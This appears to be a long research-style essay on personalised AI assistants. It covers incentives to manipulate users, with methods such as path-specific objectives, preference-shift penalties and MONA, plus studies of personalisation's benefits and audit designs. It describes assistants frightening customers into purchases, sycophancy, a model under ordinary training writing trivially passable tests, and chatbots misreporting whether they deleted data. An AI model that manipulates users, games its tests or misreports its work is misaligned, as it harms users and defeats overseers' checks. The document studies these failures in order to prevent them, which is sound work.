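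A control incentive requires both links. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a theorem from 2021 which states that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over a variable X if and only if it contains a directed path of this form:

action → X → reward

Other variables may lie along the way. The path shows that an incentive is possible, and the actual quantities determine whether it exists. The definition compares two expected rewards under the system's best policy:

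E[U(X_a)] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward, and X_a is the value X would have had if the system had taken some action a. Suppose a phone assistant earns the most by frightening its customers. If it made the same pitch but customers were only as afraid as a calm answer would have left them, sales would fall. Expected reward differs between the two cases, so the assistant has a control incentive over fear.

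If an assistant is rewarded for sales, its causal diagram includes a path from its recommendation to a user's fear of bills, then to her purchase and the assistant's reward. Scoring recommendations against the needs she had when she arrived removes that path, and so removes the assistant's incentive to influence her fear.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Removing the incentive to change users is harder when the reward legitimately depends on what they do. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into parts that the system may influence to increase its reward and parts that it may not, which they call delicate state. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them and a system that tried to shift them could do damage.

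Their method, the path-specific objective, scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed the default. The score includes everything the action achieves other than by changing the delicate state.

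Suppose 30 of every 100 customers buy plan A after a plain comparison of the two plans, and 40 buy it if the assistant opens with a warning about surprise bills, with the extra ten buying only because the warning frightened them. Ordinary training on sales scores the warning at 40. The path-specific objective scores it by how many customers would buy after hearing the warning if they were only as frightened as the plain comparison would have left them. That number is 30, so the warning scores no higher than the plain comparison.

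Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns a small reward. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
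| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. For the constrained agent, the person's position is delicate, so training scores every action as if the person were still on the path. The short way is worth nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The loss of nine points is intended, because the measured reward leaves out the harm to the person. If barging were counted as a loss of 11 points, the standard agent would end with −1 and the constrained agent would still have 1.

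In this game, a penalty for barging would have worked just as well. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can say how large the penalty should be, such as a change in someone's political views.

The constrained agent still responds to changes it didn't cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. Similarly, an assistant trained on sales, with customers' fear as the delicate state, would gain nothing by frightening a calm customer, but it could still gain by presenting plan A as protection to a customer who arrived frightened. To prevent this, the developer would have to either treat the purchase itself as delicate, so that sales no longer affected the score, or require the same recommendation for anxious and relaxed customers.

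### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on other researchers' simulated recommender system, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point for each click, and users who clicked became more likely to return. Users also became more interested in the topics the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, so a recommender that made its users more predictable could spread.

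The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to gain from users' loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. They tested three defaults: interests as they would have developed under random recommendations, interests following an assumed natural trend, and interests fixed at their starting values. All three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the default based on random recommendations reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training, and loyalty changed at about the same rate.

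The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time for a network with a single layer of 100 units, in a simulation where the researchers could compute the alternative history directly. This figure is a poor guide to the work a language model would require, because its developer would first have to build a believable simulation of its users.

### Harm without an incentive

The method slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused drift, because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they showed the same topic more often.

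Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, that is, if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face many different influences. But no general method exists for proving that a state is stable, although an example can prove that it is unstable.

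They also describe how an unstable case could arise. If the content that most interests a user, given her present views, also makes those views more extreme, a system that simply shows her that content will radicalise her. Sycophancy in a chatbot could have the same effect, because agreement may make a user more certain of her views even if the assistant is not rewarded for changing them.

The path-specific objective also does not penalize a system for harm it causes through the delicate state. The scoring assumes that the customer's fear stayed at its default level, so an answer loses no points for alarming her needlessly. A developer would need another safeguard against careless harm.

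### Why experiments cannot supply the score

To calculate a path-specific score, a developer has to know how a customer would act if she had heard the warning about bills but was in the state of mind that a plain comparison would have produced. No customer can be in that position. A randomised trial that gives some customers the warning and others the comparison shows only how each group acts in the state of mind produced by the answer it received.

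The difficulty arises when an action changes something that affects both the delicate state and the reward. The warning might teach a customer that plan B charges extra for data. This could frighten her, an effect the score should exclude, but it could also give her a sound reason to choose plan A, which the score should include. Her purchase alone does not show how much the fear and the reason each contributed. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem to show that, except for effects within a single time step, experiments cannot identify these quantities without further assumptions.

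A simulation avoids the problem because its designer can set fear and knowledge separately, but the result is only as good as the simulation. Developers can also use a rough estimate of the default state. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the assistant's incentive to change the customer, as long as it does not depend on the action being scored. Errors in the estimate can still make the assistant's advice worse.

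### Frozen preferences and outside raters

A frozen preference model is the simplest form of this idea. The developer learns what a user wants, saves a record of it, and scores all later answers against that record, even if the user's wishes change. Farquhar and colleagues show that this amounts to a path-specific objective with the delicate state fixed at its starting value.

The phone assistant could record at the start that the customer needs a large data allowance, makes few voice calls and has a limited budget, and then be scored against that record. It would get no reward for persuading her to spend more. But if she learned halfway through that a relative abroad could only take ordinary calls, her needs would really have changed, and the assistant would be penalised for recommending the right plan. The developer could let her update the record herself, but if the assistant could talk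 her into an update, it would again have an incentive to influence her.

Another option is to have paid reviewers, rather than users, rate the answers. The reward then no longer depends on the user's state of mind. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will rate its answers, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on reviewers in general, and if reviewers hold the conversations themselves, it again has information about the person rating its answers.

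### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how a system changes people and penalising the change. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then compare this prediction with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers have decided to trust:

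D = Σ E[x · u − x · u_safe]

At each step, x is the item the user picks, u describes her preferences under the recommender, and u_safe describes the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. The product x · u is how much the item is worth to her. If a video is worth 8 to her after months with the recommender but would have been worth 5 if her tastes had developed without it, that step adds 3 to the distance.

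One definition of a safe shift allows no change from users' initial preferences, but people's tastes also change for ordinary reasons. Carroll and colleagues therefore prefer "natural" shifts, which they approximate by predicting how tastes would develop if a recommender chose items at random.

In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next click, did so less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender had an advantage because it was trained to produce safe shifts, but it still generated engagement.

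A penalty counts every predicted change in the user, whether or not the system gained from it, so it can address side effects that a path-specific objective does not. But it also penalises good changes that are missing from the list of safe ones. For example, a film recommender would lose points for introducing someone to a genre she came to love. The predictions may also be wrong for a new recommender that behaves unlike any in the historical records.

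### Short-sighted training

Some manipulation takes several steps. The phone assistant might make a customer nervous in its first message, earn her trust in the second and recommend plan A in the third. Training that rewards the whole conversation for a sale also reinforces the first message.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes credit for later rewards by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what happened, because if the score depends on outcomes, the system can again gain from plans the overseer does not understand.

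The researchers use a causal influence diagram to prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but solved the problems better.

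Short-sighted training would stop the phone assistant from learning to prepare a customer for a later sale. It would not stop manipulation within a single message, and the researchers state that it cannot fix sycophancy of that kind. Much of the harm Williams and colleagues observed took only one message, because the therapy and political conversations ended after a single answer. If the customer herself supplies the approval score, the assistant also still has an incentive to influence her.

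A system trained with MONA also misses any good strategy that its overseer cannot recognise in advance. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

None of these papers reports using its method on a publicly deployed language model. The papers on delicate state and preference shifts tested their methods in games and simulated recommenders, and *MONA*, the paper on short-sighted training, tested a commercial model only in tasks built for the experiment.

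### Choosing a default for a chatbot

To apply a path-specific objective or a preference penalty to a chatbot, a developer has to decide what would otherwise have happened to the user. A video service can reasonably use random recommendations as that baseline, but random text doesn't work as a baseline for a conversation.

The assistant might stay silent, leaving the phone customer with whatever beliefs she had on arrival. If she mistakenly believed that plan A included foreign calls, a path-specific objective that treated all her beliefs as delicate would not reward the assistant for correcting her, and a preference penalty might lower its score for the resulting change.

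The profile-blind answer is a better candidate for the default, because it isolates what the assistant gains by using her personal information. But if the assistant frightens everyone about bills, the profile-blind answer will do so too, and the method will treat that as normal. The default also should not come from the model being trained, because it would then shift along with the behaviour it is meant to check. An older, fixed version of the model would avoid this.

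For a purchase, the most defensible default may be a plain comparison of the options, written or checked by someone who earns nothing from the sale. The developer would estimate what customers believe and feel after reading it, then score the assistant as if its own customers had reached the same state. The assistant could still raise its score by matching plans to customers' needs. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement, and it depends on observing what customers believe. Farquhar and colleagues list that as a difficulty, along with drawing the correct diagram and deciding, as an ethical matter, which states are delicate.

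### The tutor

A tutor's job is to change what a student believes, so a rule against gaining from changed beliefs seems to forbid teaching. Suppose a girl asks an AI tutor to help her learn fractions, and the tutor gets reward when her homework is correct. If all her beliefs are delicate and the default is what she knew at the start, training scores each lesson as if she still could not add fractions. The tutor then gets no reward for explaining the method and can raise its score only by giving her the answers.

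Her understanding of fractions therefore has to be outside the delicate state. This fits the definition of steering, because she asked the tutor for that change. Her trust in the tutor, her political opinions and her parents' willingness to renew the subscription can remain delicate. The developer could then reward the tutor for her results on a test that it neither writes nor marks. A reward based on her own ratings would be worse, since the tutor could earn it with easy lessons and praise.

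Some beliefs are hard to classify as delicate or not. A student who thinks she is bad at mathematics may stop practising, so a lesson can affect her test result through her confidence. If the developer treats confidence as delicate, the tutor is neither rewarded for encouraging her nor penalised for discouraging her. Otherwise, the tutor can be rewarded for whatever makes her practise more, whether that is building her confidence honestly, flattering her or frightening her about the exam.

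An overseer's approval could help here. An experienced teacher could judge each lesson in advance, approving encouragement that responds to real progress and rejecting threats, even if they would raise the test score. This is close to what *MONA* proposes and has the same drawback, because the tutor would learn only methods that the teacher recognises as good. The teacher would also have to know the student well enough to tell when praise was deserved.

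On contested subjects, the reward needs a narrower target. If a student asks for help with the economics of the minimum wage, an AI tutor could earn reward when she can explain the evidence and the main arguments on each side. Her own opinion would be treated as delicate, meaning the tutor earns nothing for changing it. Someone still has to choose which evidence to include in the lesson, and a biased choice could change her opinion even though the tutor isn't rewarded for that. If she asks the tutor to prepare her to argue one side in a debate, she has requested a one-sided lesson, but the tutor should still earn nothing if she comes to believe that side.

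## What the limits cost in helpfulness

Any limit on profiles removes some personalisation that users want along with some that could steer them. If a limit hides from an assistant that a phone customer is deaf, she gets worse advice. To estimate this loss, researchers first have to measure how much personalisation helps users. By some measures it helps the average user very little, but by others it protects people from dangerous advice.

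### How much people prefer personalised answers

*PRISM-X* brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model. Another had extra training on the earlier ratings of all participants, and a third also learned a short code for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the user in its prompt, which is how most products personalise.

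| Version of the model | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

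Most of the improvement came from training on many people's ratings. Learning each person's own preferences added about 1.5 points out of 100, and ten cents a week to what people said they would pay, though the ten-cent difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The version with a description in its prompt did worse than the standard model, largely because its answers were shorter. Removing that description would apparently not have made the model less helpful to the average participant.

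Users also tend to give higher ratings to some of the behaviour that a limit should reduce. An AI judge scored the two trained versions about half a point higher for sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, than the two untrained ones, and 0.46 points higher for specificity. With answer length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rise of 2.25 in users' ratings, and each extra point of specificity with a rise of 4.88. Multiplying these figures suggests that sycophancy accounts for roughly 1.1 points of the trained versions' lead in ratings and specificity for roughly 2.2, though the associations may not be causal. Still, if ratings fall after a developer imposes a limit, part of the fall may come from the loss of flattery that users are better off without.

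The participants discussed their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing, or anything they liked. The experiment therefore measured their preferences in answers more than their need for the AI to know particular facts, such as a customer's deafness.

### Fitting advice to a person's values

People who ask for advice often have to choose between things they value, and an assistant that knows their priorities can take those priorities into account. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested this with the profiles of 152 Americans, who had completed a questionnaire covering 19 values such as achievement, power and concern for others. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflicted.

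Their method selects the values that matter for each request. A language model rates every value's relevance, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Software multiplies this by u, the importance of the value to the user compared with her other values:

s = u × r

The two values with the highest s go into the prompt. Suppose a woman scores 1.5 for tradition and 0.8 for security, and asks whether to leave a stable job. If tradition has a relevance of 0 and security a relevance of 1, the prompt lists security as one of her values but omits tradition, though tradition matters more to her in general. The prompt also includes up to two relevant values that she considers unimportant.

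The match in the table is the rank correlation between the user's values and those expressed in the answer, so a match of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic facts | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
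| Selected values, plus training to express them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The selected values produced a better match and better reasoning than the full profile did. A limit that keeps the irrelevant parts of a profile from the model can therefore improve an answer. Demographic facts made almost no difference, so a ban on using them would have made the answers only slightly less helpful to these users.

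AI judges produced these scores, and human readers saw smaller effects. The 51 people who rated answers found the selected values only 0.19 points stronger, on a six-point scale, than in answers written without a profile. Human ratings of logical quality also fell less, from 4.10 with no profile to 3.88 with the selected values and training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether advice reflected a person's priorities, but did not test whether it led anyone to a better decision.

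### Accessibility

Neither experiment measured how much personalisation benefits disabled people. Kirk and colleagues argue that it could help models serve people who have special communication needs, speak a dialect, mix languages or write English as a second language. They consider this benefit likely but do not estimate its size.

An average rating is a poor way to detect a large benefit to a few people. Suppose one customer in 200 is deaf, and personalisation raises the value of her answer from 0 to 100 by giving her a plan she can use. If nobody else gains, the average rises by half a point. A trial the size of *PRISM-X* would include two or three such customers and could easily miss the effect.

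### When knowing the user makes an answer safer

Limiting the personal information an assistant receives can keep it from recognizing when ordinary advice would be dangerous for a particular person. Suppose a woman who has recovered from an eating disorder asks for a plan to lose weight quickly. An ordinary diet plan might suit most people who ask, but it could make her ill again. If the developer has blocked all health information from the model's input so that the model can't use it to influence her, the assistant has no information indicating that it should respond differently.

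In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much such circumstances matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that contained no personal details. Healthcare and finance professionals had written profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

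Answers written without the user's profile scored about 5 ("safe") when rated for a generic user. The same answers scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people, who had the most serious problems.

Users could in principle supply the missing facts themselves. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either those that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither approach fully closed the gap. The researchers did not validate the AI judge against human experts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

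Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, compared models' answers with and without knowledge of the user. On their benchmark of 14,000 scenarios from seven sensitive areas of life, access to the user's circumstances raised safety scores by up to 43.2%. They also built a system that questions the user until it has enough information to answer. It raised safety scores by 31.6%, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. A developer who restricts stored memory could recover much of the lost safety this way, though conversations would be slightly longer.

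Even when current models have a user's profile, they often fail to make their answers safe for her circumstances, according to *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025). Having them reason step by step before answering improved safety with little loss of helpfulness, but most models remained inadequate. Profiles can also make answers less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that harmless personal memories can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

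### Whether models can tell when a preference applies

A limit would not make an AI system less helpful if software could block every unwarranted use of a profile and allow every warranted one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested how well eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, make this distinction, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair contain the same request and the same remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

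In one pair of situations, the user's remembered preference is for hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user's wristband holds plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose from four written replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the urn coffee in the second. When it wrote its own reply to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

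All the models had this difficulty. They got both situations right in 23.6% (Grok 4.6) to 66.4% (Claude Opus 5) of pairs when choosing from written replies, but in only 3.6% to 18.3% when writing their own answers. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the answers they wrote used the preference in both situations.

The scoring may be stricter than a user's judgment. Even implicit reliance on the preference counted as use, and the researchers excluded answers that gave one recommendation for each circumstance, though such answers may be good advice. Language models also wrote the situations and judged the answers. But the gap between choosing an answer and writing one is a concern for any developer who relies on multiple-choice tests, because users mostly see answers the model has written.

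Neither a stricter prompt nor removing the memory solved the problem. The stricter prompt raised the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both situations 54% of the time. In the multiple-choice test, the same prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to use a preference that applied. With no memory, GPT-6 Astra's unwarranted reliance on the preference fell from 67.4 to 11.3 on a 100-point scale, but its warranted reliance also fell, from 78.3 to 11.4.

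A retrieval gate would also handle these cases poorly. When Lu and colleagues tested one that judged relevance, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A taste in coffee is relevant to a question about coffee whether or not the user can afford it. A component that judged whether to apply the preference did much better, separating the two situations by 62.7 points out of a possible 100.

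### How strict a gate should be

A gate can wrongly withhold a memory needed for the request, or admit one whose use is unwarranted. A stricter gate usually prevents more unwarranted uses but also withholds more memories that are needed.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, 30 of which need something from memory. A loose gate allows 90% of the needed uses of memory and 20% of the unneeded ones, while a strict gate allows 70% and 5%.

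| | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed uses allowed | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Needed uses lost | 3 | 9 |
| Unwarranted uses allowed | 14 of 70 | 3.5 of 70 |

The strict gate loses six more needed uses and prevents 10.5 unwarranted ones. If L is the cost of a lost use and U is the cost of an unwarranted use, the strict gate is better when:

10.5U > 6L, or U/L > 0.57

The strict gate is therefore justified only if an unwarranted use of memory does more than 57% as much harm as losing a warranted one. This threshold depends on how often requests need memory. With the same two gates, it falls to about 15% if only 10 requests in 100 need memory, and rises to 200% if 60 do. Other things being equal, a general chatbot should have a stricter gate than a health assistant whose users mostly ask about their own conditions.

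For recipes, both mistakes usually do little harm. If the assistant forgets that a user dislikes mushrooms, or leaves them out when she is cooking for a friend who loves them, she can ask for another recipe. The ratio may be close to the threshold, so either gate would work. But forgetting an allergy could put her in hospital.

In medicine, losing a needed fact can do serious harm. The assistant might suggest a painkiller that reacts badly with a drug the user already takes. Using an unneeded fact can also do harm, for example if the assistant blames a new symptom on an old diagnosis of anxiety. But if losing a needed fact does on average five times as much harm as using an unneeded one, the ratio is 0.2 and the loose gate is better.

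The strict gate is often better for purchases. A customer can usually restate her budget in a sentence, so losing that memory does her little harm, whereas an unwarranted use of her fear of bills could leave her with a two-year contract she did not need. If the second mistake does twice as much harm as the first, the ratio is 2, well above the threshold. A company that earns a commission should not set this ratio itself, because it may profit from the unwarranted uses.

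The case for the strict gate is even stronger for political questions. Few of them need a profile, which lowers the threshold, and a user who wants an answer based on her own views can say what they are. If the system uses her profile when it shouldn't, she gets a slanted answer that looks neutral. If this happens to many voters, some of the harm falls on other people.

These examples also show that a developer should vary the level of strictness within a subject. The phone assistant could take a customer's deafness into account on slight evidence that it is relevant, but consider anxiety only on strong evidence. It could also ask a question when it is unsure, as Wu and colleagues' system does. If the customer answers in a few seconds, blocking a useful detail does less harm, and a strict gate is easier to justify.

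The error rates in this example are invented, and *PairPref* suggests that 20% and 5% would be optimistic for memories that concern the same subject as the request. Many unneeded memories in ordinary use concern other subjects and should be easier to exclude. The calculation also counts every lost use equally, although nine lost uses could mean a minor annoyance for each of nine users or nine useless answers for one deaf customer.

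### Who bears the cost of a limit

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that models trained on averaged preferences already fail people with minority preferences. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness, and the 40% get answers that suit them less well. A user who is in the minority on formality, detail and style is poorly served on all three. By this argument, a limit on personalisation reduces helpfulness most for the people whom the default suits least.

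*PRISM-X* gives this position only modest support. Training on pooled ratings improved ratings about three-quarters as much as individual training did, so averaging the preferences of a varied group worked fairly well for most participants. But this result is an average over a disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking sample, and it does not show how people with unusual preferences fared. Personalisation may not help those people either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that answers matched users' values least well when users put power, status or achievement first, even after personalisation. They suspect that models more easily express the cautious, prosocial values that training already favours.

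Gârbacea accepts that a detailed profile could help a system manipulate people, but replies that averaging manipulates them too, by imposing majority norms on everyone. Gârbacea considers the risks of personalisation manageable and the losses from refusing it certain. This reply overlooks that an averaged model, though it may push everyone towards the same opinions, does not single out anxious customers for a frightening sales pitch. The losses are also less certain than Gârbacea suggests, since they were small for the average *PRISM-X* participant and nobody has measured them for most minorities.

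Kirk and colleagues favour personalisation within bounds set by society, but they point out that people whom a system's defaults serve badly may have to do more unpaid work to adapt it. A limit could add to that work. Suppose a developer forbids the phone assistant to infer or remember disabilities. A hearing customer gets a suitable plan without explaining anything, while a deaf customer has to describe her needs every time. A limit on inference would be fairer if she could choose to save the fact that she is deaf after stating it once.

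The bounds that Kirk and colleagues propose are mainly meant to protect people other than the user, for instance from a model that someone has personalised to produce racist material. They offer less protection against steering, where the person harmed is usually the user. Developers would also set many of the bounds themselves, possibly with profit in mind, so the company selling the phone plan would have considerable freedom to decide how its assistant may use a customer's anxiety.

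Zhou and colleagues treat personalisation as a constrained modifier of the system's objective. The system first discards every answer that breaks a constraint and then chooses the one that suits the user best:

best answer = the answer with the highest U_soft among those that satisfy every active constraint

U_soft measures how well an answer meets ordinary preferences. For the phone customer, a constraint against manipulation would exclude any pitch that exploits her anxiety, even if it would please her. The assistant could then use the fact that she is deaf to choose among the remaining answers. If satisfaction and manipulation were instead combined in a weighted sum, enough satisfaction could outweigh the manipulation.

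This approach fits the evidence better than unrestricted personalisation or a blanket ban because it allows different limits for different facts and requests, but it still reduces helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues want the strongest controls on health information and signs of vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues found that generic advice is most dangerous for people in poor health or serious financial difficulty, so these people could lose the most if the constraints are too broad. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive caution and recommend that people be able to challenge and revise the constraints. The system also has to recognise which constraints apply to a request, and the models in *PairPref* were bad at a simpler version of that task.

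### Whether a user may waive a limit

A user who knows the risks might still want an assistant that uses everything it knows about her. Gârbacea would let her inspect, correct, override and delete what the system has learned, or opt out of personalisation, but not ask for false information or for answers that endanger others. Kirk and colleagues would let her choose within limits set by law and the developer, because choices at one level cannot override rules set at a higher level.

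John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit personalisation that harms nobody else. It suggests that a user should be able to waive a limit on steering that exists only to protect her. The argument is weaker when the company asking for the waiver stands to profit from it, or when the limit concerns politics and other people are affected.

Zhou and colleagues make consent one of the conditions for using sensitive information, so a user's consent can lift some constraints. But they do not allow gains in satisfaction to compensate for breaking a constraint against deception. They leave open who should have the authority to define the constraints.

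Whether a user can waive a limit also depends on where the developer built it. A developer can set a retrieval gate separately for each user, so the phone customer could allow the assistant to use her health information when she shops. She could not waive a limit on the training reward in the same way. If all customers share one model, rewarding it for changing her preferences would also affect customers who had not agreed. The same applies to invariance training, unless the developer keeps a separately trained version for people who opt out.

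People seem to care about making this choice themselves. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated personalisation based on preferences they had stated or answers they had rated 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information. Psychological characteristics and physiological responses were among the least acceptable sources. Participants saw chat history as useful but felt that using it reduced their autonomy.

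A single switch for all personalisation would be a poor form of waiver. It would force the deaf customer to choose between a plan she cannot use and an assistant that also has information about her anxiety. She should be able to let the assistant use only the fact that she is deaf, only for shopping, and to withdraw that permission later. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a precondition for using value profiles. To make consent revocable, a developer would also have to keep the released information out of training, because deleting a stored fact does not undo what a model has learned from it.

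The assistant should not be rewarded when a user agrees to a waiver, or it would have an incentive to talk her into one. Some users may want a limit that is hard to waive. A recovering gambler who has told his assistant never to suggest casinos might ask it to lift the restriction on a bad evening. The developer could let him set the limit at once but make him wait a day to remove it, if he agreed to the delay when setting it.

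## Writing and testing the requirements

Suppose a customer lets the phone assistant take her deafness into account, but not her anxiety. She cannot tell whether it complies, because she sees only the answers it gives her. To protect her choice, engineers have to turn it into software requirements, and an auditor has to compare the answers that different customers would get.

### A specification for the phone-plan assistant

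This specification covers questions about choosing a phone plan. Its lists and limits are examples, and an assistant that sold insurance or gave health advice would need different ones.

1. Input: When a customer asks about plans, the software may give the model her stored accessibility needs, typical calls and data use, budget and current contract. It must withhold every other stored fact, including her marital status, her moods and her attitude to experts.
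2. Answer: Among customers with the same needs, no other personal fact may change the chance of recommending any plan by more than five percentage points. The same limit applies to which plan comes first, which warnings appear, and whether the tone is alarming or reassuring. Vocabulary, sentence length and layout may vary freely. The price, contract length and cancellation terms appear in fixed text.
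3. Reward: No training score may depend on what a customer buys, how long she stays, how she rates the answer, or what she believes or feels afterwards. Reviewers who earn nothing from sales score each recommendation against the needs she had at the start.
4. Log: For every recommendation, the software records the model version, the operator's instructions, the stored facts that entered the input, the answer, and the commission on each plan.
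5. Display: Beside the recommendation, the customer sees which stored facts entered the input and what commission the company earns. She can remove a fact and ask again, or ask for an answer that uses no stored facts.

| Clause | Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Store invented facts in test accounts, ask about plans, and inspect the text the model receives | The software admits a barred fact, or one the customer deleted | The model infers anxiety from the customer's wording |
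| Answer | Compare answers to customers who have the same needs but differ in one barred fact | Anxious customers get different recommendations | Every customer gets the same biased pitch |
| Reward | Inspect the training code, and score the same answer with and without a sale | Training rewards sales | The model learned to please or pressure users before the company acquired it |
| Log | Hold test conversations and compare them with the log | The software omits or changes entries | The log lists a fact but not how the model used it |
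| Display | Compare the display with the log, then remove a fact and inspect the next input | The display omits a fact, or removing one has no effect | The customer never looks at the display |

The input test has to examine what the model receives, because the assistant's account of it is unreliable. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a chatbot may wrongly describe whether it has carried out a request, and recommends testing whether data has been deleted or only temporarily suppressed. An auditor could plant an invented fact, delete it, and check a month later whether the software has recreated it from old chats. Even a permitted fact can hint at a barred one. For example, a switch from a family contract to a single one may suggest a divorce.

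The fixed text in the second clause has a legal basis. *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that some countries may require cancellation terms, withdrawal rights and product warnings to be the same for every customer. The company should write this text in plain language, because the assistant could not simplify it for a customer with dyslexia.

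A five-percentage-point limit is too loose for rare recommendations. It would let the assistant recommend an overpriced plan to 1% of relaxed customers and 6% of anxious ones, a sixfold difference. A cap on the ratio between the two rates, like the one defined earlier, would prevent this.

To test the reward clause, an auditor should read the code and also use the reward model to score the same answers under anxious and relaxed versions of a request. The second test is needed because a reward model can have biases that nobody programmed, such as the racial and gender bias that Demir and colleagues found in one.

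The log should record what the software did, without relying on the model's account of itself. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested such accounts by having models sort the claims in their own personalised answers into supported facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications, and it argues that such self-monitoring misleads. The log is a sensitive record of customers, so the company should keep it from sales staff and delete entries after each audit.

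### A matched-pair audit, step by step

The answer clause needs the most elaborate test. To find out whether a customer's anxiety changes the recommendation, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the fact to test, the features to count and the largest permitted difference. This prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient comparison afterwards.
2. Collect several hundred realistic questions about phone plans, in varied wording.
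3. Write two versions of the customer for each question, with the same budget and the same need for calls and data. Make one version anxious about bills and the other relaxed. Ask someone who does not know the purpose of the test to check that their needs match.
4. In one set of pairs, put the anxiety only in stored memory. In another, let it show in the customer's message too.
5. Give each version to a fresh account, in random order, using the same release of the assistant and its normal settings.
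6. Have software extract the recommended plan, and have judges who cannot see the profile rate the tone and warnings.
7. Calculate the difference between the two groups and its margin of error.

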